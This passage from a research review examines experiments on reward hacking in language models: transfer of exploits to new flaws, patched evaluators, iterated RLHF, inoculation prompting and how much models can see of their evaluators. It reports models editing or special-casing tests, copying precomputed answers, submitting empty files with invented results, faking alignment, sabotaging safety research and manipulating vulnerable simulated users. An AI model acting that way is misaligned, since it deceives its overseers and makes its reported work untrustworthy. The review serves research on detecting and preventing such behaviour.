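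In a separate test on three small models, the team fixed the finetuning set at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were hacks. Hacking began earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. This supports the idea that retained habits determine how quickly models relearn to hack. It does not fully supply the missing control, because o4-mini's solutions came with summaries of its reasoning, from which the models could have learned about the check as well as the exploit.

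A third control would introduce a flaw that the model had never had a chance to exploit. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, exploiting the flaw left open in each branch had earned reward since the first step, so a model that moved to it could have been doing more of what it already did. If the model moved quickly to a flaw introduced only after step 180, and a control model of equal coding skill did not, exploits retained from earlier training would be a much less likely explanation.

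### Patches that the model can read

If a model represents its evaluator, announcing a patch should change its behaviour at once, before any further training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment outside coding that partly tests this. The researchers built simulated versions of regulations, such as airline ticketing rules, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write strategies that score well under them. After each iteration, they wrote a patch for every loophole the model had exploited and added it to the next prompt. For 32 environments based on real regulations, they first removed amendments that regulators had made, then measured how many of the corresponding loopholes the model rediscovered.

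With weight updates, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. With frozen weights and the same growing list of patches in its prompt, it rediscovered 43%. A frozen model that sampled its whole budget of strategies at once, without seeing any patches, rediscovered 54%. Reading about closed loopholes did not, on its own, make the model better at finding open ones. On invented rules, weight updates had no consistent advantage over the frozen model that sampled all at once. They led it by 52% to 44% on one set and trailed it by 52% to 61% on another.

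This is only a weak test of targeting. The prompt contained the rules, the scoring scheme and a request for strategies within them, so a model could find loopholes by following its instructions. The historical loopholes may also have appeared in its pretraining data.

The experiment exposes a problem with counting exploits after a patch. When Liu, Mou and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, most scores peaked early, but the number of recorded loopholes kept growing. The patches had often prohibited a visible feature of the old strategy but left its mechanism available, so many later strategies used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the patch. Counting these as new exploits would overstate how far the model had retargeted.

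Patches can also miss flaws that nobody has seen. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi prepared coding environments for training by having an AI agent attack them. The agent tried known exploits and searched for new ones. It found many that had not appeared during training and that the existing fixes did not cover. The developers repeated the process until the agent found no more in any environment. A similar search would help in a branch where all the known flaws are patched. Without one, a low hack rate could mean that the model has stopped exploiting, that it has nothing left to exploit, or that its new exploits also fool the gold tests.

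### Refreshing a learned reward model

A learned reward model has no list of flaws to fix, so developers can instead collect new preferences about the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and optimize the policy again. Repeating this process is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model would reduce losses from overoptimization, with each round helping less than the last.

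Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated the process with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's scores narrowed from round to round. Improvements levelled off after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

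The best results came from training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far, which also gave later reward models more data. But reward models trained only on the newest round's preferences still did much better than the first round's reward model. At a KL divergence above about 200 nats, gold scores were negative for policies trained in the first round but still positive for those trained in the fourth. Fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset, probably because they covered the kinds of output the policy had begun to produce.

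Wolf and colleagues also compared ways to start the policy in each round. Restarting it from its original checkpoint was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

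Wolf and colleagues point to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged optimization as the reason the damage persisted when the reward model changed. This is a simpler explanation than a persistent exploit, because an algorithm cannot reinforce better answers if the policy no longer produces them. Beigi and colleagues' model may have recovered more quickly partly because it could still write correct programs and its new reward came from the gold tests themselves. A failure to recover after a patch is therefore poor evidence of an exploit unless researchers also check how varied the outputs are.

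Developers can also update the reward model throughout training. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy was trained on mathematics against a fixed reward model. At around step 120, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52% as its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The collapse evidently depended on the reward model staying fixed. This result is consistent with both a trained-in exploit and targeted exploitation, since a changing evaluator makes either harder to sustain.

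Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. The narrowing gap that Wolf and colleagues report does not rule this out. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so its own errors would not show up as a gap.

A repaired reward may also work only for the policy that shaped it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by McKinney and colleagues (2023) that rewards learned during one policy's training can fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper tested its repaired rewards on new policies with different random seeds, and also with longer training than was used during the repair. The rewards mostly still worked, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated with much longer training. Training a fresh policy on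 the patched evaluator is therefore a useful addition to the branching design. If the fresh policy also finds an exploit, the patched evaluator still has a flaw that ordinary training can lead a policy to exploit, even without habits left over from the old policy.

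## Whether trained models exploit flaws they have not met before

In the branching experiment, the model had already earned reward from the flaws left open. A held-out-flaw experiment avoids this problem. Researchers train a model on tasks whose evaluators have certain flaws, freeze its weights, and then give it tasks whose evaluators have only other flaws. The model has never earned reward from the new flaws, and it cannot gradually learn to exploit them because its weights are frozen.

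Suppose the training tests for the record-sorting program do not count the records, while the new tests count them but check the order of only the first hundred. A model that has learned the habit of dropping repeated records will keep dropping them and fail. A model that looks for what its tests miss should sort the first hundred records and leave the rest unsorted, provided it can see the tests or work out what they check. Sorting only the first hundred would be near transfer, in which a model exploits a new flaw in the same domain. In far transfer, the new flaw is in a different domain with a different kind of evaluator, as when a model trained on flawed coding tests flatters a judge that rates essays.

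A high rate of exploitation on the new tasks means little without comparisons. Any long training run can change a model, so researchers need a copy of the model trained for just as long on the same training tasks with the flaws fixed. They also need to know how often each model finds the new flaws when asked to look for them, because a model can get better at exploiting flaws without becoming more inclined to do so. Code with ordinary bugs can also pass incomplete tests, so researchers have to check that they haven't counted such code as an exploit.

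### New flaws in coding tests

*Steering RL Training* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems where the model could replace the function that tested its code. The prompt mentioned that function by name. After training, the researchers changed only the name, drawing replacements from a list of ten, and the model still hacked 79% of the time. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so training with the loophole caused the behaviour.

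The model had evidently learned more than one name, but a habit of replacing whichever function the prompt mentions would produce the same result. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly and replaced the function anyway. That looks like a habit, though a model unsure of its answer might also replace the function in case the answer was wrong. Unlike most of the others, this experiment has a matched control, but it doesn't test the model on a different kind of flaw.

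*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tests whether models exploit types of flaw that were not in their finetuning data. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker serves as the gold evaluator. They first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. They then finetuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

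When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open-weight OpenAI model) both found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%. Finetuning had improved Qwen's success when asked, so the model had become better at exploiting flaws, with little change in its inclination to do so.

The GPT-OSS result is good evidence of near transfer, but it has a simpler explanation than a search for flaws. Every problem description contained a hint from which the model could deduce the exploit, often presented as a specification or an error message. Finetuning may have taught GPT-OSS a habit of acting on many kinds of hints. One could test this by finetuning another copy on honest solutions to the same problems, hints included, and comparing the two copies with and without the hints.

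In a follow-up, EleutherAI finetuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits from a larger set of problems, and the model's exploit rate on the test problems rose from about 0.03% to 61%. Copies finetuned on ordinary benchmark data or on "misaligned" data never passed 10% on any exploit type, which counts against any finetuning, or any training on bad behaviour, having the same effect. However, the control data differed from the exploit data in style, format and content. The write-up is also inconsistent about which set of exploits the model was finetuned on, so the test exploits may not have been new to it.

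The model's first successful uses of the test exploits looked accidental. In 35 of 56 successful exploits at one early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Later in training, this was true of only 32 of 192.

Khalifa and colleagues took the models that had learned to cheat at their number game and tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, with up to three tests per problem visible. A language-model monitor flagged solutions that copied values from those tests or returned a constant. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% before training to 41% after for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most hacks during training had instead disabled the check, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models' disposition to exploit proxies had generalized.

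Two details weaken that conclusion. Disabling the check often meant making a function return "true" for any input, which is close to returning a constant on HumanEval. The measure can also rise without any increase in hacking, because it excludes solutions that fail the visible tests. If a model goes from 75 passing solutions to 10, and three of them are hacks in both cases, its measured hacking rate rises from 4% to 30%.

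Penalizing hacks during training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to as low as 15%, so the transfer depends on how strongly training rewarded hacking. But the penalties also preserved the model's honest performance, so the higher rate without them could reflect a loss of skill. A better control would be the copy finetuned on data without hacks, which stayed honest on the number game. Its hacking rate on HumanEval would show how much of the increase comes from training on the game itself.

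The broadest test of near transfer is Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open-weight models, on coding environments that required many different exploits. In held-out environments, both models tried to hack much more often than before training.

The models' exploits often resembled ones they had found in training. One held-out task tested whether a model would speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed. The trained model mostly hacked the task another way, by computing results in advance and reusing them during the timed part. It had already found in training that it could precompute answers before a timer started. In a maze task, the model could have found and gamed the file that defined its reward. It seldom looked, but when it did, it found the file and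 gamed it. More generally, the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of transferable tricks and a mild preference for using them. This fits the results better than a general habit of searching for flaws, though a penalty on long outputs may have discouraged exploration. They compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with copies trained for as long on environments with the flaws closed.

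### New domains and evaluators

The first study of reward-hacking generalization, *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, repeatedly finetuning the model on its own best-of-n outputs. The four training datasets rewarded relatively minor hacks, such as telling people what they already believed. After 15 rounds, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on average across four held-out datasets.

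The increases varied widely. Hacking rose by 19 percentage points when the model had to choose between a sound program that failed one faulty test and a program written only to pass the tests. It rose by one point when the model, acting as an email assistant, could hide a complaint about itself. The expert-iteration experiment had no control copy trained for as long on rewards for honest answers. Separate finetuning and prompting experiments used honest examples as a control and found smaller increases of 1.3 to 2 times. The tasks were multiple choice, and some prompts stated how the answer would be scored, so the model could find the flaw with little searching.

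In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) arranged flawed tasks in order of seriousness. Wang and colleagues report that in such a curriculum, success at easier forms of gaming made later exploitation of the evaluator more likely, and in some cases the model tampered with its reward without any training on tampering. They take this as direct evidence that models trained with flawed evaluators can learn a reusable way of exploiting rewards. But each stage of a curriculum prepares the model for the next, so the last stage may be a fairly small step from the one before. Comparing models trained on single stages would help show whether the model had learned something general or had extended its most recent habit.

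Reward hacking learned from supervised examples can also transfer to new tasks. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) finetuned models on conversations in which an assistant games its evaluation, many of them unrelated to computing. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models later hacked unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and that some also became misaligned in other ways. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a later experiment with GPT-4.1 models, in which training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of seriously harmful hacks from 28% to 78%. Training on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, and the experiment lacked a control using held-out tasks with a different structure. Both studies also gave the models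 a cheating assistant to imitate, so neither shows whether reward alone would have had the same effect.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, Beigi and colleagues measured far transfer between two of the exploits they tracked during training. Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy, or giving in to users who disagree with a correct answer, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. These increases were about 62% and 42% as large as those from ordinary reinforcement learning on sycophancy and code gaming, respectively.

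These figures are striking, but their baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. The experiment lacks a control in which a copy of that model is trained for just as long on coding problems with hidden tests. Any training that damages a chat model's knowledge or confidence might make it give in more often when a user objects. The training also, unusually, rewarded the model for evading a detector as well as for a high proxy score. A model that learned to disguise exploits in one domain may generalize differently from one that only learned to collect reward.

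The transfer probably did not come from a single reward-model flaw present in both domains. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector on the reward model's internal activations in one domain and tested it in another. It worked fairly well between sycophancy and padding, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random exploit above a random genuine answer, so guessing gives 0.5.) When one of the domains was code gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, even though training the model on code gaming produced the strongest spillover in its behaviour.

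Skill at finding loopholes can transfer outside coding. Liu, Mou and colleagues trained a model only on simulations of real regulations and tested it on invented regulations. Its best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than a model trained on the invented regulations. That checkpoint was chosen from several by its test score, which overstates the advantage somewhat. The prompts asked for loopholes, so the result is evidence about the model's ability to find them more than its inclination to look for them.

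### Loss of quality, weakened restraint or a cheating character

A model may hack more on unfamiliar tasks without having learned to look for flaws. Training may have made its work worse in general, so that more of its faulty solutions happen to pass. Or training may have weakened a restraint that kept the model from using exploits it could already find.

Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, and in that text, people who cheat on tests often behave badly in other ways. According to the cheating-character explanation, rewarding hacks may therefore make a model act more like a cheat in general. These explanations make different predictions.

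| Explanation | New flaw, no request to hack | Asked to hack | No score to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws | More exploits, including unfamiliar ones | The same or more | No change |
| Loss of quality | More failures, some of which pass by accident | No more, perhaps fewer | Worse work |
| Weakened restraint | More of the exploits within the model's reach | Little change | More misconduct where it brings an advantage |
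| Cheating character | More exploits | Little change | More misconduct, and other traits associated with cheats |

The last column is the most useful for separating a search for flaws from a change of character. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told models about possible exploits, through prompts or training documents, and then trained them on the company's own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated tests, where they pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. A habit of looking for flaws in scores would not explain this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misconduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

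Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open-weight models and openly available training environments. They included the right control, the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. Most runs learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but misalignment was inconsistent and appeared mainly in two tests. In one, the model can expand its own role by framing a colleague for a compliance violation, and one run of Olmo 3 7B did so 65% of the time. That model's control had also drifted towards misalignment, so hacking may not account for the whole effect. GPT-OSS 120B showed hardly any increase in misalignment when prompts described the exploits.

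Yudelson and Ivanov ran the Anthropic team's six misalignment tests on their own two models and found almost no change. The same models did become broadly misaligned after supervised training on insecure code, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov had not given their models documents about reward hacking, and they suggest that such documents may lead a model to treat hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. Their models hacked unfamiliar tasks without the misconduct that the character explanation predicts.

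Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested that explanation more directly by inventing a new association. They finetuned Llama-3.3-70B on about 19,000 generated documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions (answers that judge acts by their outcomes), then trained it to hack coding tests. This model gave consequentialist answers much more often than the original model or models trained only on the documents or only to hack. No reward had favoured those answers, and they offered no advantage in hacking, so neither a search for flaws nor weakened restraint explains them. The experiment lacked a control in which the document-trained model received the same reinforcement learning on patched tests, which would show whether hacking in particular triggered the change.

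### Prompts that permit hacking

If a hack changes a model's character because of what the hack implies about the model, permission to hack should reduce the effect. Suppose we treat a model as a mixture of an honest character with a weight of 99%, who hacks 1% of the time, and a cheat with a weight of 1%, who hacks 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one hack raises the cheat's weight to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. If the prompt allows hacking, the honest character might also hack 90% of the time, and the cheat's weight would stay at 1%. Training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows how the same hacks could have different effects depending on whether the prompt allows them.

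In this method, called inoculation prompting, researchers add permission to hack to the training prompts and remove it for testing. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it prevented broader misalignment even though the models still hacked. Jose and Stastny reproduced this with five training runs per condition. Learning to hack increased misalignment in models trained without permission, but hackers trained with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Loss of quality therefore cannot easily explain the misalignment, since the models trained with and without permission had learned to hack the same tests. Weakened restraint still could, because a model needs no restraint against something it has permission to do.

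Other results are less favourable. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving a model permission to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov instead told a model that already hacked never to do so, but kept rewarding its hacks. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but misalignment did not increase. Misalignment would probably have increased if breaking a rule weakened the model's restraint or suggested that it had a bad character, although this phase lasted only about 50 steps.

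Permission to hack also seems to work differently in a prompt than in training documents. Jose and Stastny finetuned the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking usefully helps developers find and fix flaws. The model endorsed this view, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without the documents or permission, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment.

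*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a rival account of why permission works, describing inoculation as breaking the link between what a model learns from a flawed reward and how it behaves in deployment. On this view, the model may have learned to misbehave only when the permission is present. Similarly, Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking itself nearly disappeared once they removed an instruction to exploit the loophole. *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, reports that inoculation gave only modest and variable protection.

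Testing the models on tasks with no score to exploit, with the permission still in the prompt, would help distinguish the two accounts. The models should still behave well if the permission prevented a change of character, but the misconduct should return if the permission only confined that change to prompts that include it.

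## Varying the evaluator's weaknesses and what the model can see of them

Researchers can also test a finished model by giving it the same task many times and changing only the evaluator's flaws, or how much the model can see of them. This requires no further training, so it works even on commercial models that outsiders cannot train. If the model exploits a flaw only when it has information about that flaw, a fixed habit is unlikely to explain the behavior.

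These experiments are difficult to interpret because information about an evaluator can both direct the model towards a flaw (aim) and supply something the model needs to exploit it (opportunity). *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents in commercial use that read cached answer keys in their environment and passed every case, although their true capability was 68%. However willing they were to cheat, they could not have copied the keys without access, so we can learn from their score how much access raised it, but little about their aims.

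### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose researchers write two versions of the record-sorting tests, one that counts the records and one that doesn't, and show the model either the task with the test code or the task alone. In each of the four conditions, they count how many of the model's programs drop repeated records. The model can write a program that drops repeats without seeing the tests, so it has the same opportunity in every condition.

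The table gives invented results for two models.

| Share of programs that drop repeats | Tests hidden, flaw present | Tests hidden, flaw absent | Tests shown, flaw present | Tests shown, flaw absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 58% | 2% |

The main effect of showing the tests is the average change it causes, which is 30 percentage points for model A and zero for model B, whose average is 30% either way. The interaction is the effect of the flaw when the tests are visible minus its effect when they are hidden. It is zero for model A and (58 − 2) − (30 − 30) = 56 points for model B. Seeing any test code makes model A drop repeats more often, whether or not the tests would catch it. When model B can see the tests, it drops repeats far more often if the tests would miss it. A researcher who only compared visible tests with hidden ones would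 therefore suspect model A of targeting the flaw, when it is model B that does so.

The experiment should count every program that drops repeats, not only successful hacks. Tests without the flaw count the records, so a program that drops repeats fails them and by definition can't be a successful hack. Counting only successful hacks would give Model A rates of 30%, 0%, 60% and 0%, and therefore an interaction of 30 points, even though what the tests check doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

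Interactions also take many runs to measure. With 100 programs in each condition, the standard error of model A's interaction is about 9.5 points, twice that of the main effect.

Even a large interaction has other possible explanations. The model may have learned to react to a particular piece of test code that accompanied easy rewards in training, so the flaw should be new to it. And if the exploit requires information from the tests, such as the expected answers, the interaction could arise just because the model can only carry out the exploit when it can see the tests. Researchers can check for this by explicitly asking the model to exploit the tests in each condition, to measure what it is able to do.

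### Visible and hidden scoring code

The best-known comparison is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI agents. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which it could see the entire scoring function. It hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set of agent tasks.

METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier to bypass and primed the model to consider bypassing it, increasing both opportunity and aim. It adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that the two task sets used different scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent). METR also searched for hacks differently in the two sets. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where it had found hacks. On HCAST, another language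 model flagged suspicious runs for people to review.

The hacks were concentrated in a few tasks. On RE-Bench, METR found them in 21 of 21 runs of one task, 12 of 28 runs of another and 6 of 24 runs of a third. It found none in the other 55 runs, although the scoring function was visible there too. The HCAST hacks came from one task and one family of related tasks, where o3 hacked in 8 of 24 runs. Counting only tasks and task families with any hacks, the rates were 53% on RE-Bench and 33% on HCAST, a much smaller difference than the overall one. Most of the overall difference comes from how many tasks had an exploit that o3 used, which may depend on how the scoring code was written as well as on whether o3 could see it.

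The task with hacks in every run would be a good one for testing the effect of hiding the scoring function while changing nothing else. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent rerun of that task in which a language-model judge flagged all ten of o3's attempts as reward hacking, so even a modest effect of hiding the function should be easy to detect.

In another RE-Bench task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems, assuming it had access to them when there were none to read. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. They resemble model A's behaviour when the flaw is absent, though a mistaken belief about the task would also explain them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that one cannot tell from symptoms such as gaming an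 evaluation which of the four Goodhart mechanisms caused them.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied models' access to the tests while keeping the tasks fixed. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by changing an expected answer, and told models that the written task took priority. Only a program that violates the task can pass, so they used the pass rate as the cheating rate. When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on SWE-bench.

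Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. This was close to inevitable, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer it has never seen. The result does not show that the models stopped trying to cheat. Hiding the tests also made honest success harder, lowering scores on the original, solvable tasks.

In a third condition, the models could read the tests, but their edits did not count. This restored honest performance and worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop models that wrote special cases for the tests or changed how their programs compared values. The difference between full and read-only access mostly reflects opportunity, since the model sees the same tests in both conditions. The difference between read-only and hidden tests reflects both opportunity and aim.

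The model can also learn about the tests from feedback. In most experiments, Zhong and colleagues allowed up to ten submissions and told the model which tests had failed. This raised the average cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 33% with a single submission to 38%. A condition with hidden tests therefore also has to withhold this feedback.

### What changing the instructions adds

Instructions can change a model's behaviour even when the tests and the model's access to them stay the same. On Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt, which asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It cheated 1% of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The same change cut o3's cheating from above 85% to 33%.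 Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when only the request to pass all the tests was removed. On the SWE-bench tasks, an option to flag a faulty task for human attention cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

METR had far less success with instructions. On the task where o3 always hacked, it planned a hack in its first response in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when METR asked it not to cheat, 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended. One likely reason for the difference is that the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt describes the problem to look for and includes an instruction for what to do instead, while "Do not cheat" has neither and leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating.

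GPT-5's drop to 1% rules out the possibility that test code triggers exploitation regardless of instructions. It is weaker evidence of targeting, because the instructions changed how the model interpreted its task without changing its information about the evaluator's flaws.

### When the writer is also the judge

A model can also exploit a language-model judge without any change to its weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues (2024) had the same language model write essays, rate them, and revise them over several rounds in response to its ratings. The model's ratings diverged from those of human readers. The gap depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and the judge shared.

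Sharing context changes both factors in the two-by-two design. The judge's earlier comments give the writer more information about the judge, and the revision history might lead the judge to rate the latest draft more generously. To separate these effects, researchers could show the writer all the judge's comments while showing the judge only the current essay, then reverse the arrangement. If the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings grew only when the writer could see the comments, the writer's information would be the more likely cause.

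### Weaknesses that agents find for themselves

In a realistic task, nobody tells the model about the evaluator, but it may come across relevant files while working. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and processing data. The system prompt did not mention evaluation or oversight. Some of the grader's files were in folders that the agents could read, a setup Thaman considers common in public benchmarks.

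In one run, o3 had to find matching entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. Without access to that file, it solved the task honestly. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, inferred that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

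R1-Zero's exploit seems to depend on what it had read, as targeted exploitation requires. A direct test would leave the checking program readable but change it to open the trained model. If R1-Zero then did the training, its behaviour would depend on what it could see of the evaluator. The o3 case is less informative because removing the answers also removed the opportunity to exploit them.

Thaman also tried four ways to harden the environment, separately and together. The table shows the exploit rates averaged across models and tasks.

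| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was done | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter and better protected grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The changes barely affected task success, which was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% with all four in place. Restricting file access mainly limits what the model can see, while stricter grading mainly removes flaws, so these two changes roughly match the factors in the two-by-two design. The ablation tested each change alone and all four together, so it does not show how those two interact. If each change cut the exploit rate by the same proportion whether or not the others were in place, all four would bring it down to about 1.3%, not far from the observed 0.8%. Some of the reduction is automatic, because an agent cannot read a file that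 has been removed.

Less visibility sometimes coincides with more exploitation. When Thaman linked steps into longer tasks, exploit rates rose sharply at five steps, and the fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data or criteria the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can no longer verify its own work. In METR's comparison, by contrast, hacking was more common where the scoring was visible. Visible scoring code gives a model material for an exploit, but it can also help an honest model confirm that its work is right, so the main effect of visibility could be to increase or decrease exploitation.

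The difficulty of the honest solution also matters. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase could be chance. If hiding the tests makes a task harder, it can make a model more likely to try to cheat while leaving it fewer ways to do so, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

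### Two models with the same base

Thaman also compared two models that share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). These intervals are about what 2 and 38 exploits in 275 attempts would give. The gap was between 11.7 and 15.1 percentage points in each of the four task families, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

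Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the models' later training differed in many ways. It is still good evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training made exploitation more common. However, reinforcement learning could have taught R1-Zero either a collection of habits, such as fabricating a missing result, or a tendency to study the checking program and act on what it finds. Running both models with readable checking programs that had no flaws would help separate these possibilities. Habits would continue even though they no longer worked, while targeted exploits should largely disappear.

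### Long tasks with hidden grading

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) kept the final grading out of the models' reach in every run by having an isolated program score the finished work on hidden cases. Fourteen models each attempted 26 engineering tasks eight times, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Of the 2,912 runs, 38 (1.3%) contained an exploit attempt. In ten of these, all from one design task, the submitted programs returned stored examples. Cole and colleagues consider this the least clear-cut kind of exploit attempt, and excluding it lowers the rate to 1.0%.

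These figures include attempts that failed or that the agent reversed, so they are better evidence of the agent's aim than a count of successful hacks would be. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the seeds that generated them.

We can't attribute the difference between this 1.3% and METR's 30.4% to hidden grading, because the models, tasks and definitions all differ, and OWE-Bench has no comparable runs with visible grading. While building the benchmark, Cole and colleagues gave agents the grader's source code, but also told them to maximize their scores without doing the intended work. Repeating those runs with the ordinary instructions would provide the missing visible-grading condition.

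The agents could see some example cases, and their work scored 18 points higher on these than on the hidden cases. Some of this gap arose because some hidden cases were designed to differ from the examples. Where the two kinds of case were alike, the gap averaged 10.6 points. Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast their scores from records of their runs, and the models forecast an average gap of only 5.5 points. A model that knowingly fitted its work to the examples should forecast a larger gap.

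Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, 35 points, and overestimated its hidden scores the most, by 40 points. This looks more like a habit of fitting visible cases than targeted exploitation. Cole and colleagues speculate that such a habit could come from training that rewards passing visible tests, but they did not test this. Forecasts made after a run may also be poor evidence of why the model made its choices during the run.

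### Evaluators that are easier to fool

Evaluators can also differ from one another, and a model that exploits only those that are easy to fool must be responding to some difference between them and the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate those users and behave appropriately with the others, a pattern that could easily be missed in an average over all users.

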